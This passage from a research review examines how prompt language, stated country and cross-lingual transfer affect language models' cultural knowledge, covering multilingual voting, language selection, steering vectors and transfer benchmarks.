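In the first task, the model read a debatable statement about social norms, such as that it is wrong to keep your health a secret, and chose one of four replies. Two agreed and two disagreed, each for a different reason. The researchers used only statements that 25% to 75% of human raters had agreed with. The second task had 105 requests for names, such as writers who inspire the model. Each version of a request produced ten names, for a total of thirty, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every name by nationality, ethnicity and region. In spot checks, about 90% of the labels were correct.

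The measure of variety is normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

normalised H = H / H_max

Here p(c) is the share of answers in category c, and H_max is the highest entropy possible for that number of answers. The score is 0 if all answers fall in one category and 1 if they are spread as evenly as possible. If two versions produce the same reply to a statement and the third produces another, H is 0.637. With three answers and four possible replies, H_max is ln 3, or 1.099, so the score is 0.58.

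The researchers also scored agreement while ignoring the reasons. The three answers could then only be unanimous, which scored 0, or split two to one, which scored 1, so the average score is the share of statements on which the three versions disagreed.

| Three versions of the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 70B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 7.6 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
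| English, high temperature | 12.8 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 16.4 |
| English, random personas | 15.0 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 8.6 |
| English, basic cultural cue | 17.2 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 20.8 |
| English, richer cues | 24.5 | 10.2 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| Three languages, basic cue | 21.0 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 46.5 |
| Three languages, richer cues | 24.7 | 19.0 | 22.2 | 46.9 |

High temperature makes a model's choice of words more random. The personas had jobs, such as nightclub security guard, but no stated culture. Using three languages with the richer cues produced the most disagreement in all four models. The scores that count reasons were also higher with three languages, and Llama 70B's rose from 0.050 with reworded English to 0.304 with three languages.

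The gains on names were smaller. Reworded English prompts scored between 0.31 and 0.33, and the best multilingual version scored between 0.41 and 0.43. Apart from the cultural prompts, the strongest alternative to the multilingual version was showing the model its earlier names and asking for ten more, which scored between 0.36 and 0.38.

How much of this comes from the language and how much from the cue depends on the model. With the richer cues, GPT-4o's versions disagreed almost as often in English (24.5%) as in three languages (24.7%). For Llama 8B, the same cues had almost no effect in English, but translating the prompts raised disagreement from 7.0% to 46.9%. Wang and colleagues also report that changing the language without a cue did not increase diversity in preliminary experiments. In an appendix, they nonetheless attribute most of the increase to the use of several languages. They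 base this on a comparison that keeps the cue and changes the language, which shows the effect of adding translation to a cue but not the effect of translation alone.

### Real and invented names

A more varied list is of little use if the people on it do not exist, so Wang and colleagues took 105 Chinese names, each paired with a profession, from the answers to each of four kinds of prompt. Three annotators looked up every pair on Google and Wikipedia and judged whether someone with that name worked in that profession.

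| Cue | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 92 of 105 valid (88%) | 77 of 105 valid (73%) |
| Richer | 97 of 105 valid (92%) | 85 of 105 valid (81%) |

Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. The richer cues also helped, by 8 names in English and 5 in Chinese. This is the study's best evidence that the language affects accuracy as well as variety, although it covers only one culture and one kind of fact. The annotators were in the United States and had to be fluent in English, so they may have missed real people known mainly from Chinese websites.

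### Variety and accuracy

Choosing "agree" or "disagree" by coin toss would produce a two-to-one split on 75% of the statements, a higher share than for any of the models. High entropy can therefore come from guessing as well as from a wider range of views. Llama 8B, the smallest model, gave the most varied answers. It passed a basic check, choosing the one sensible reply over three nonsensical ones on nine of ten questions in each language, but ten questions are too few to rule out a good deal of guessing.

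For debatable norms, more disagreement among the versions still brings the answers closer to how people respond. If a share p of people agree with a statement, three people picked at random will disagree with probability 3p(1 − p), which is between 56% and 75% for the statements in this test. But on a question of fact, such as the date of a festival, at least two of the three versions are wrong if they all give different answers.

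Entropy also doesn't measure which cultures the answers come from, so a list drawn up in English, Chinese and Japanese can score well without including any Ethiopians. If each of the three versions listed ten people, all from one country, and the three countries were different, the nationality score would be ln 3 / ln 30, or 0.32, slightly below the 0.335 that GPT-4o scored with reworded English.

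Increasing the number of languages from three to five made the answers more varied still. GPT-4o gave more varied answers with Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French alongside English, while GPT-4o-mini did so with Nepali, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian. Some of GPT-4o-mini's extra variety may be mistakes, since it chose the sensible reply in only seven of ten cases in Nepali. The researchers left out the Llama models because those models followed instructions too poorly in these languages.

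To check accuracy, the researchers gave three of the models school mathematics problems. Multilingual prompting barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores but lowered those of GPT-4o and Llama 70B by around 5%. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format. Llama 70B scored 24.4% in English, 23.2% in Chinese and 12.8% in Japanese, where it often wrote full sentences instead of just the number the test required.

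### Rules for combining the answers

Suppose a system asks a language model which holiday brings families together in Assam and gets "Bihu" in Assamese, "Diwali" in English, Hindi and French, and "Holi" in Spanish. In BLEnD, all five people from Assam answered "Bihu".

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List every answer | Bihu, Diwali, Holi | The user has to know which is right |
| Summarise | Perhaps "Diwali, and for some Bihu" | The model that summarises decides what to keep |
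| Choose at random | Bihu one time in five | Accuracy is only the average over the languages |
| Majority vote | Diwali | A shared mistake wins |
| Most self-consistent language | Diwali, if English repeats it more reliably than Assamese repeats Bihu | A model can repeat a mistake reliably |

Wang and colleagues listed all the answers. For other uses, they suggested summarising the answers or choosing one at random, but they did not test either method. Listing suits a request for singers or recipes but works poorly for a question with one right answer.

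The last rule collects several answers in each language and keeps the language whose answers agree most often. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary when it guesses, but models can be confidently wrong. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *1+1>2*, tried a related signal, the uncertainty in a model's word choices, to decide between English and Chinese. Classifiers that used this signal with Llama 2 7B picked the better language at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

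Having a model pick the best answer introduces its own bias. *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* (2025) found that models acting as judges tend to prefer answers in high-resource languages even when those answers are wrong. In the example, that would favour "Diwali". Translating all the answers into one language and removing any mention of their original language before the judge sees them should reduce this bias. But it would also remove useful information, since an answer about Assam from the Assamese version arguably deserves extra weight.

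### When a majority vote fails

Take an invented question with two possible answers. The model is right 70% of the time in the local language and 30% of the time in each of four others, perhaps because text in those languages repeats the same misconception. The vote is right if at least three of the five answers are. This can happen in two ways:

- The local answer is right (0.70) and so are at least two of the other four (0.348).
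- The local answer is wrong (0.30) and at least three of the other four are right (0.084).

If errors are independent, the chance that the vote is right is

0.70 × 0.348 + 0.30 × 0.084 = 0.27

A vote would therefore cut accuracy from 70% to 27%, which is worse than the 38% from choosing one of the five answers at random. At least one of the five is right 93% of the time, but the vote would usually discard the correct answer.

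The outcome depends on the model's accuracy in the other languages. In the last column, the four other versions always give the same answer as one another.

| Accuracy in each other language | Vote, independent errors | Vote, other four always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% | 60% |
| 70% | 84% | 70% |

If errors are independent across languages, voting is more accurate than asking only in the local language once accuracy in the others passes about 59%. If the other four languages always give the same answer, they outvote the local language, so voting helps only if they are more accurate. Real models fall between these cases because their answers in different languages come from the same training data and share many of the same errors.

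Voting works better on open questions because the wrong answers can differ from one another. If the model correctly answers "Bihu" in two languages and names three different holidays in three others, "Bihu" wins with two votes. Voting can still fail if the model falls back on a popular default in many languages, such as "Christmas" for every family holiday.

Weighting the votes would help if the developer knew how accurate the model is in each language. With two options and independent errors, the best weight for a language with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is +0.85 at 70%, zero at 50% and −0.85 at 30%. In the invented example, the four other languages would get negative weights, so their votes would count for the opposite answer and accuracy would rise to 84%. But the best weights differ by culture and by type of question. English should get a high weight on culture-agnostic questions,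 where Zhang and colleagues found that models do better in English than in other languages, but it may need a low weight on questions about Assamese holidays.

### Experiments with voting

Diskind and colleagues ran the most useful test of voting so far, with six models including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used two sets of factual questions, one about subjects with a Wikipedia article in only one of twelve languages and the other about subjects with articles in each of thirteen languages. Another model judged whether each answer was right, and the researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand.

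They compared a majority vote with an open choice, in which the model reads all the answers, chooses one and justifies its choice, and is told that the majority may be wrong. The last three rows below use the open choice for facts from a single Wikipedia and the majority vote for the other facts.

| Method | Answers per question | Facts in one Wikipedia | Facts in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1 | 38.4% | 54.6% |
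| Reasoning in the question's language | 1 | 44.6% | 62.1% |
| Translation into English | 1 | 47.6% | 66.2% |
| Language chosen by the model | 1 | 53.1% | 70.4% |
| Question's language, repeated | 13 | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| One answer in each language | One per language | 54.0% | 72.3% |
| Language chosen by the model, repeated | 13 | 59.3% | 75.0% |

Asking in many languages beat asking many times in one, so the gain does not come only from extra attempts. But on facts from a single language edition of Wikipedia, asking in the full set of languages scored 54.0%, little better than the 53.1% from one answer in a language the model chose after reasoning about where the fact came from. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The method of combining answers also made little difference: a majority vote scored 53.4% and the open choice 54.0%.

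A perfect chooser, able to spot the right answer whenever any language produced it, would have reached 79.3% on these facts. This figure overstates the promise of the remedy, because more attempts also produce more lucky hits. A perfect chooser among 13 answers in the question's own language would have reached 71.6%. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) likewise found that, on exam questions and reading comprehension, a perfect chooser beats a majority vote and improves as the number of languages grows. But on questions with four options, a perfect chooser would find a right answer among five random guesses 76% of the time, so such gains on multiple-choice tests should be interpreted cautiously.

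*Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?* tested up to 17 languages on difficult science questions and found that using more languages can also add noise. Multilingual voting beat voting among English answers only when the set of languages was well chosen. Diskind and colleagues had the model predict the three most useful languages for a question. On facts from a single Wikipedia, combining the answers from those three scored 54.8%, about the same as using every language.

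### Choosing a language for each question

If one language is much better than the others for a question, finding that language helps more than collecting votes across languages. Huang and colleagues made an early attempt at this, testing six models on English and Chinese versions of five question sets. A small classifier first predicts whether the question needs knowledge that is scarce in the user's language, as an English question about Chinese history might. If so, the model chooses a better language and answers in it, and the translated reply either replaces the original answer or is merged with it.

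On one set of questions originally written in English, GPT-4's score in Chinese rose from 48.0% to 64.4%, while its English score stayed at 67.1%. This narrowed the gap between the two languages from 19 points to 3. These scores compare languages on the same questions, so they don't measure the gap between cultures. The largest gains also came from the easiest case for this remedy, translating English questions from Chinese back into English.

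Results were less consistent on questions about China asked in English. Yi-34B, a Chinese-built model, improved from 33.3% to 55.8% and GPT-4 from 56.7% to 58.4%, but a Chinese version of Llama 3 fell from 30.7% to 24.2%. On open questions in English, merging answers raised GPT-4's quality score from 7.32 out of 10 to 7.54, while replacing them lowered it to 7.12. The method doesn't change answers to questions about the user's own culture, so someone who asks in Amharic about Ethiopia would get the model's ordinary answer.

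In *Language Specific Knowledge*, Agarwal, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) chose languages by testing them in advance. They grouped several thousand training questions by topic, had each model reason about them in 16 languages, and recorded the most accurate language for each group. The model then reasons about each new question in the best language for the nearest group. They tested nine small and medium-sized models on BLEnD, on statements about national customs from the CultureAtlas dataset, and on everyday social reasoning.

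On CultureAtlas, the method's accuracy was 10.4% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative. On BLEnD, it beat English by 23.6% on average but only matched using each model's single best language for everything. Some of the English scores are suspiciously low. Gemma 3 12B got 24% on BLEnD in English, no better than guessing among four options, and 51% when it chose its own languages. Trouble following the English instructions would explain its low English score better than a lack of knowledge.

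Agarwal and colleagues' method also beat a majority vote over all 16 languages, by 1.8% on BLEnD, 63.4% on CultureAtlas and 49.7% on social reasoning. The last two margins are surprisingly large, and errors in matching answers across languages could explain part of them. The best language for a group of questions was often not the local one. For the group about China, different models did best in Italian, Portuguese, Russian or Chinese. With 16 candidate languages and a few hundred questions per group, some languages rank first by chance, and accuracy tended to fall as the groups became smaller and more numerous.

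When these models chose a language without such testing, they mostly picked English. The larger models in Diskind and colleagues' study chose better when prompted to consider where a fact came from. One model was asked in Portuguese which ingredient goes into Gloriao, a traditional drink, besides burnt sugar, water and spirits. It answered lemon zest when it worked through English. When it chose the language itself, it identified the drink as Portuguese, stayed in Portuguese and correctly answered coffee.

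Developers can also train a model to make this choice. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *x1*, had models reason about the same question in English and in one other language, then fine-tuned them on the reasoning that led to the better answer. On an English-language test of cultural knowledge covering 45 places, scores rose from 70.9% to 72.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), from 78.2% to 81.6% for one with 14 billion, and from 81.3% to 82.0% for one with 32 billion. Although the largest model gained less than one point overall, Ye and colleagues found that the net benefit on questions where the model changed language persisted as models grew, whereas on school mathematics it shrank.

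### Calls and translation

Asking a question in five languages with separate translation takes 14 calls instead of one: four to translate the question, five to answer it, four to translate the answers back and one to combine them. If the model translates within each answering call, the total falls to six, but a model with poor Amharic then has to do its own translating. The versions can run at the same time, so waiting time rises less than the number of calls.

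Choosing a language takes less computation per question than combining answers from several. Huang and colleagues' classifier reduced the average time from over 9 seconds to under 6.5 when one question in twenty needed another language. Agarwal and colleagues' method first requires 128,000 answers per model, because it uses 8,000 training questions in 16 languages. It then needs 15 fewer answers per question than voting in all 16, so it makes up for the initial computation after about 8,500 questions. Agarwal and colleagues found that a table of best languages made for one model also worked reasonably well for others, so several models could share that initial computation.

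### Which cultures gain

Voting can widen the gap between cultures. Suppose a model answers questions about two cultures with 70% accuracy when asked in each culture's local language. In four other languages, its accuracy stays at 70% for the first culture but falls to 30% for the second. With the earlier two-option question and independent errors, a majority vote across all five languages raises accuracy to 84% for the first culture and lowers it to 27% for the second. The gap grows from zero to 57 points, and average accuracy falls from 70% to 55%.

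Choosing a language for each question avoids this problem if the local language is among the candidates. Agarwal and colleagues' 16 languages did not include Amharic, Hausa, Assamese or Persian. So when they tested the simple rule of asking in a country's main language, they asked about Northern Nigeria, Assam and Iran in English, and about Ethiopia in Arabic.

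## Whether the language or the named culture does the work

Translating a question about family holidays from English into Amharic changes the language, and it may also change which country the model assumes the question is about. If most of the benefit comes from the assumed country, adding "in Ethiopia" to the English question would do as well and need no translator. Separating the two effects takes four versions of each question:

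| | No country in the prompt | Country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English | What do people here usually drink? | I live in Turkey. What do people here usually drink? |
| Turkish | The same question in Turkish | The same two sentences in Turkish |

In the left column, the language is the only clue to the country. BLEnD names the place in its questions, so its results belong in the right column. Users often leave the country out of their prompts, so the left column is closer to how people use chatbots.

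### Language as a weak cue

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) used this design to compare English with Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when the question mentioned Japan, where most pumpkins are green. The model could give the local answer, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it.

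The benchmark has 11,974 questions with two options each, and in most of them one option is American. In some, the model chooses which of two names is more likely to be the user's, or which of two cities the user probably lives in. Others are about food, customs and laws. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote some of these, and the rest come from CulturalBench, an existing test, with the country names removed. The researchers asked each question twice with the options swapped, because models can favour an option because of its position.

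They then calculated what they call the explicit–implicit localization gap:

gap = local answers in English with the country stated (%) − local answers in the local language without it (%)

Across seven models, the gap was usually above 10 points. It fell from 37 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 20 for the 70B version, and from 35 for Gemma 2 9B to 22 for the 27B version. The largest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali. Part of that gap may come from the model's weak Bengali rather than from leaving out the country, since the formula changes both the language and the mention of the country.

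The results for Gemma 2 9B show that the language contributed little. Guessing would score 50%. The last column covers a different technique, described below.

| Country | Language only | Country stated | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| France | 59.7% | 89.5% | 67.2% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 91.3% | 70.1% |
| United States | 59.9% | 89.5% | 74.3% |

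Stating the country raised the average from 58.6% to 88.9%, but the countries all gained roughly the same amount, so the gap between the highest and lowest only narrowed from 7.0 points to 5.5. The countries can be compared only loosely because each has its own questions. None of the five is among the places where BLEnD's scores were lowest.

The gain also depends heavily on the type of question. Gemma 2 9B rose from 42.6% to 100% on city questions, and from 75.2% to 86.0% on CulturalBench. With "I live in Turkey" in the prompt, a model needs no cultural knowledge to choose Istanbul over Chicago. Without that sentence, the question has no right answer, and GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. City and name questions make up 60% of the benchmark, so the 11-point gain on CulturalBench is a better measure of how much a cultural cue helps with questions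 about customs.

A single local word, such as the name of a dish, a currency or a city, can serve as the cue instead of a country. Putting one in front of the question greatly reduced the gap. Many real questions about local life already contain such a word, and a translator who replaces it with a generic English term removes the cue.

Veselovsky and colleagues also copied Gemma 2 9B's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) from one prompt's run into another's. The chance of a local answer rose and fell at the same layers, 23 and 30, whether the copied activations came from a translated prompt or from one that stated the country, though the rise was smaller for translation. Language and country name seem to work through much the same mechanism, but language has a weaker effect.

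### What stating the country costs

A cultural cue can make open-ended writing less varied. The researchers collected 30 answers to each of 24 requests, such as a bedtime story or a recipe for a local dish, and measured how similar the answers were to one another. When the prompt stated the country, average similarity rose from 0.301 to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, though the GPT-4o change is within the margin of error. Some increase is expected because 30 stories set in Turkey will share more words than 30 stories set anywhere.

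GPT-4o, acting as judge, also found the answers more stereotyped. For Gemma 2 9B in Turkish, the stereotype score rose from 0.003 to 0.222 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for faithfulness to the culture also rose, from 0.083 to 0.267. A story that never mentions Turkey is unlikely to score high on either measure. No one from the cultures concerned rated the texts.

### The steering vector

As an alternative, Veselovsky and colleagues changed the model's activations instead of the prompt. They ran many prompts with and without the country and subtracted the averages:

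v = average activation with the country − average activation without it

The result, v, is a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal space that roughly stands for "answer as for this place". While the model writes, the researchers add it at one layer:

new activation = old activation + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. In the table above, steering recovered from a quarter (France) to just under two thirds (Russia) of the gain from stating the country. It helped less on CulturalBench, raising the score from 75.2% to 78.4% at best.

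A vector made from English prompts also worked in the other languages, and one made only from questions about names worked on questions about food and customs. Even an average of the other countries' vectors helped, with scores between 63.8% and 69.1%. Since the wrong option was so often American, such a vector might only represent "not American". To check this, the researchers tried questions with options from several cultures and saw a similar improvement.

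Steered texts were about as varied as those from prompts without a country. The judge found them less stereotyped in every language but French, and more faithful in every language but Turkish, than texts from prompts that named the country. Of these ten differences, only the higher faithfulness in Bengali and the lower stereotyping in English exceeded the combined margins of error. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so people who use a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves.

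### The country a model assumes

A model may default to a particular country even when the prompt names none. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) used GPT-5.1 to help write 1,320 open questions, such as what values shape family life in a region or place, and translated them into 23 more languages. The prompt ended with "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." Another model extracted the places from each answer, with 98% accuracy on a checked sample.

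The eight models mostly chose countries where the language of the question is official. The share of such choices ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. It was highest in languages with little digital text, at 83% in Assamese and 77% in Amharic, compared with 48% in Chinese and 31% in English. Answers in Amharic mentioned 38 different countries on average, while answers in English mentioned 157.

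Outside those countries, five models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned both equally often. In English, the eight models mentioned Japan 2,893 times, close to the roughly 3,300 for all English-speaking countries together. Japan ranked first on most subjects but third or fourth on politics and history.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning to find out when this lean develops. After pretraining alone, the answers were spread fairly evenly over countries. The biggest change came with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. For OLMo 2 7B, whose developers publish a version from each stage, normalised entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at this step and barely changed afterwards. The number of countries mentioned rose from 102 to 151 at the same time, even though the answers became more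 concentrated on a few of them. The researchers ran this comparison only in English, so it cannot show where the preference for a language's own countries comes from.

A difference in the prompts may explain why these results seem to contradict the finding that language is a weak cue. An instruction to choose a place requires the model to pick a country, with only the language as a clue, whereas the pumpkin question can be answered without picking one. Having a model state which country it assumes before it answers would be a simple way to test this explanation.

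Asking in a country's language also doesn't always produce an answer about that country. A Moroccan who asks in Arabic may get an answer about Egypt. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found a similar pattern with laws and institutions. When the prompt named no country, chatbots chose the jurisdiction based on the language of the question, so a French speaker in Senegal could be given the rules of France.

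### Culture in neutral advice

Language can affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with culture. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 such questions, asking for advice on subjects such as health, business and education. They put the questions to five small and medium-sized models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, ten times each. After translating all the answers into English, they had another model assign each one to a culture: Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. It assigned most answers to the culture associated with their original language.

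Jain and Chopra's judge may have relied on superficial clues such as names. Shrestha (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, analysed 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese and found that the source language became much harder to identify after translation, and harder still when names were masked. Jain and Chopra translated the answers but left names in, and their judge had to pick one of the six cultures even for an answer with no cultural content. An Indian name in otherwise generic advice could have been enough for the judge to label it Indian.

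Their other test avoids this problem. They translated over 750 CulturalBench questions about 29 regions and found that Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied significantly with the language. Adding random strings to the questions lowered accuracy but did not produce comparable variation, so the differences between languages do not come only from the model's sensitivity to small prompt changes. Poor translations or weak language skill could still explain some of these differences.

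### Naming the country in questions of fact

Food is convenient for comparing the two cues because a dish has a home country and a list of ingredients. *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (Zhou, Karidi and colleagues, 2024) introduces FMLAMA, a dataset of 33,600 entries for dishes from 128 countries, built from the public database Wikidata. The model completes a sentence such as "Mapo tofu is a dish made with …", and the researchers rank all candidate ingredients by the probability the model gives them. Half of the prompts also name a country, as in "In China, mapo tofu is …". Native speakers wrote versions of the prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Hebrew.

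The score, average precision, rewards a model for ranking the right ingredients near the top:

AP = (1 / number of listed ingredients) × Σ (precision at the rank of each listed ingredient)

If a dish has two listed ingredients and the model ranks them first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the fourth, so AP is 0.75.

Naming the country significantly improved the scores. The effect of the language was less consistent and depended on the model and the cuisine. In English, models did best on American and Indian dishes. Llama 3 scored 36.6 out of 100 for the United States and 37.6 for India, compared with 25.5 for Japan.

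Some of the cue's benefit could come from guessing. Listing the ten most common ingredients for every dish scores 18.1 on Italian food, nearly as much as Llama 2's 19.4. A model with no training data on a dish can score higher still if "In Italy" leads it to list cheese and tomatoes.

Naming the country in English is therefore a good first step for factual questions, but it doesn't always replace translation. Ying and colleagues used everyday questions that named the country in both languages, so the model's assumptions about the country cannot explain the gains they found in Chinese and Indonesian. Where a model handles the local language well, a prompt can use that language and also name the country, the combination that gave Veselovsky and colleagues the most consistent local answers.

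### Imitating people from a country

An experiment on opinions gave the opposite result for language. In *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model*, Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin (2024) had GPT-3.5 imitate 7,286 people from 14 European countries and Israel who had taken part in an earlier psychological study. Each participant had read a news article about a coming economic decline, and some versions blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the article and how ready they were to act. Given each person's profile and the same article, the model predicted their ratings.

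The researchers estimated how much each country's ratings differed from the average, after allowing for the version of the article and for how disadvantaged people felt. They checked how often the simulated difference had the same sign as the real one. With English prompts that left out the country, the signs agreed 51% of the time, about what chance would give. Stating the country raised this to 70%. When prompts stated the country but were written in the participant's own language, agreement fell to a level that chance could explain.

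Two control runs suggest why. In one, every country got a language at random, so that all Poles might answer in Greek, and agreement was just as poor. In the other, every person got a language at random, and agreement was about as good as in English. Each language apparently shifts the model's ratings up or down by some amount unrelated to the people it is imitating. If all Polish participants get Polish prompts, then

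measured difference for Poland = difference due to the country + shift due to Polish

The shifts largely cancel out when languages are mixed within each country. They also drop out of the comparison when one language is used for everybody, because they are then the same for all countries.

A shift of this kind matters much less for questions of fact. It can turn a rating of 4 into a 5, but it will not turn "Bihu" into "Diwali" if the model knows the answer. Text in the local language also contains less information about individual reactions than about cultural facts. Polish websites record what Poles eat at Christmas, but hardly ever how a particular Pole with a given income would react to an article about immigrants. Kwok and colleagues never tested the native language without a stated country, so they showed that translation made the stated country a less effective cue, not that translation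 is useless as a cue by itself. They also used GPT-3.5, an old model, which predicted the direction of differences correctly more often than their size. For example, Greek participants rated the article 1.11 points more persuasive than average, while their simulated counterparts rated it only 0.22 points higher.

More recent work on everyday norms is slightly more favorable to translation. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), prompts in the local language reduced the error within each society by 0.02 to 0.11 scale points. The models had understated the differences between societies, and local-language prompts removed 22% to 69% of that shortfall. But when the researchers combined four societies with four languages, the larger differences were not consistently more accurate.

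### Facts and values

Cultural knowledge includes knowing what people in a place value, but a model can have this knowledge without favoring those values in its answers. For example, a model reports a fact when it states that Ethiopian families gather at Easter, but it takes a position if someone asks whether to skip the gathering and it replies that family comes first. BLEnD and FMLAMA test knowledge of facts. Kwok and colleagues tested how well models predict the attitudes of particular people, which falls between the two.

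The language of the prompt affects the positions models take as well as the facts they recall. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) scored replies to 1,623 Arabic prompts for cultural appropriateness on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 scored 3.92 on the Arabic prompts, 3.26 on the same prompts in English and 3.07 in Chinese. Scores fell for every model but one. An Arab user who switches to English may get advice that fits local values less well, even if the model's answers about local customs are equally accurate in both languages.

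Users do not always want a model to adopt local values. A Russian speaker may live in Germany or disagree with most Russians. Asking in English what Russians think leaves the user free to disagree with the answer, but translating the question can change the model's own stance without anyone asking it to. *Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 social and political topics. It found that prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in what a model treats as neutral as the choice of model did. The pattern across languages and topics was similar in each model, so switching models would not remove it.

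## How far knowledge learned in one language reaches another

The second remedy changes the training text instead of the prompt. Whether that text needs translating depends on cross-lingual transfer, a model's use in one language of what it learned in another. If facts transferred freely, a few Amharic web pages about Fasika would let a model answer questions about it in Amharic, English and Japanese. With almost no transfer, the model would need such pages in every language and would use part of its limited capacity to store the same facts several times.

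Ordinary test scores can't show whether knowledge learned in one language reaches another, because a right answer in Japanese may come from Japanese training text. Researchers therefore look for facts that a model has probably met in only one language, or add or remove training text so that a fact appears in only one. They then ask the model about those facts in another language.

### Facts from a single Wikipedia

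Tobias Meister is the German voice of Brad Pitt. Of the twelve language editions of Wikipedia that Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, compared, only the German one had an article about him. They collected articles of this kind, had Gemini write a question from each, and kept the questions that mattered particularly to speakers of that language. After translation, they had 384 questions in twelve languages. Their transfer score counts only facts that the model knows in the original language:

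transfer = questions right in both languages / questions right in the original language

GPT-4o scored 67.0% and Gemini 2.0 Pro 65.0%, while four small open models scored between 17.2% and 40.3%. These averages appear to include the original language, where the score is 100% by definition. Without it, GPT-4o would score about 64%. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. In the Qwen 2.5 family, transfer rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but a further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points. The largest models answered more questions mainly because they knew more facts in the original language.

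A shared script made transfer much easier. Gemini's scores were high among German, English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Indonesian, although Indonesian is unrelated to the others. Gemini's scores overall ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian, though the 100% is based on at most 16 questions. Facts from Hindi Wikipedia transferred to the other languages 78.6% of the time on average, while facts from the other languages transferred to Hindi 59.6% of the time. The two Hindi figures are based on different facts, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

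Some of the failures were failures of recall, since telling Gemini 2.0 Flash the original language raised its transfer score from 62.3% to 70.0%, and adding the article's title raised it to 75.8%. However, some answers counted as transfer may come from other web pages in the language of the question, because a subject can be covered there even without a Wikipedia article.

### Adding new facts

Testing on recent events rules out earlier exposure more reliably. Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025) built *LiveCLKTBench* from films, music releases and sports matches from 2025, all at least six months later than the models' newest training data. They trained six small open models on documents about these events in one of five languages (English, Japanese, Mandarin, French or Spanish), then asked multiple-choice questions in the other four. Average transfer scores ranged from 56.7% for OLMo-2-7B to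 74.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin than among the three European languages, and it was often weaker from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese-built model, transferred facts into Mandarin better than the other models did. The benchmark leaves out low-resource languages, and facts such as a film's cast or a match score are easy to transfer because names and numbers change little between languages.

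Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, got much lower figures with invented facts, such as what a fictitious company sells. They trained models from scratch on two languages and planted 2,048 such facts in the text. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. They then fitted a line to the results:

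accuracy in A = α + β_A × (appearances in A) + β_B × (appearances in B)

The ratio β_B / β_A compares how much one appearance in language B helps a model answer questions in language A with how much one appearance in A does. Averaged over both directions, the ratio was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9% for English and Arabic. At that rate, the model needs about 17 documents in the other language to gain as much as it does from one in the language of the question.

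These percentages and the transfer scores above measure different things. Thousands of documents can make a difference even if each is worth only 6% of a native one, so a model may eventually answer correctly in Arabic about a subject that English websites discuss constantly. Local customs seldom get that much coverage in English.

Gaber and colleagues traced the problem largely to a lack of shared tokens. They made a second copy of English in which every token had a different number, so the two "languages" had identical grammar and content but no tokens in common. Essentially no knowledge transferred between them, even in the larger model. This would help explain why a shared script matters, because French and Indonesian share many more pieces of words with English than Arabic and Japanese do.

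### Four cultures and one small model

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge* (Zhang, Liao and Feng, 2025) is the most direct test that uses cultural knowledge, such as customs and history, rather than facts about films or invented companies. It covers the cultures of Koreans in South Korea and of Han Chinese, Tibetans and Mongols in China. The researchers controlled all the training text, so they could check where a fact came from.

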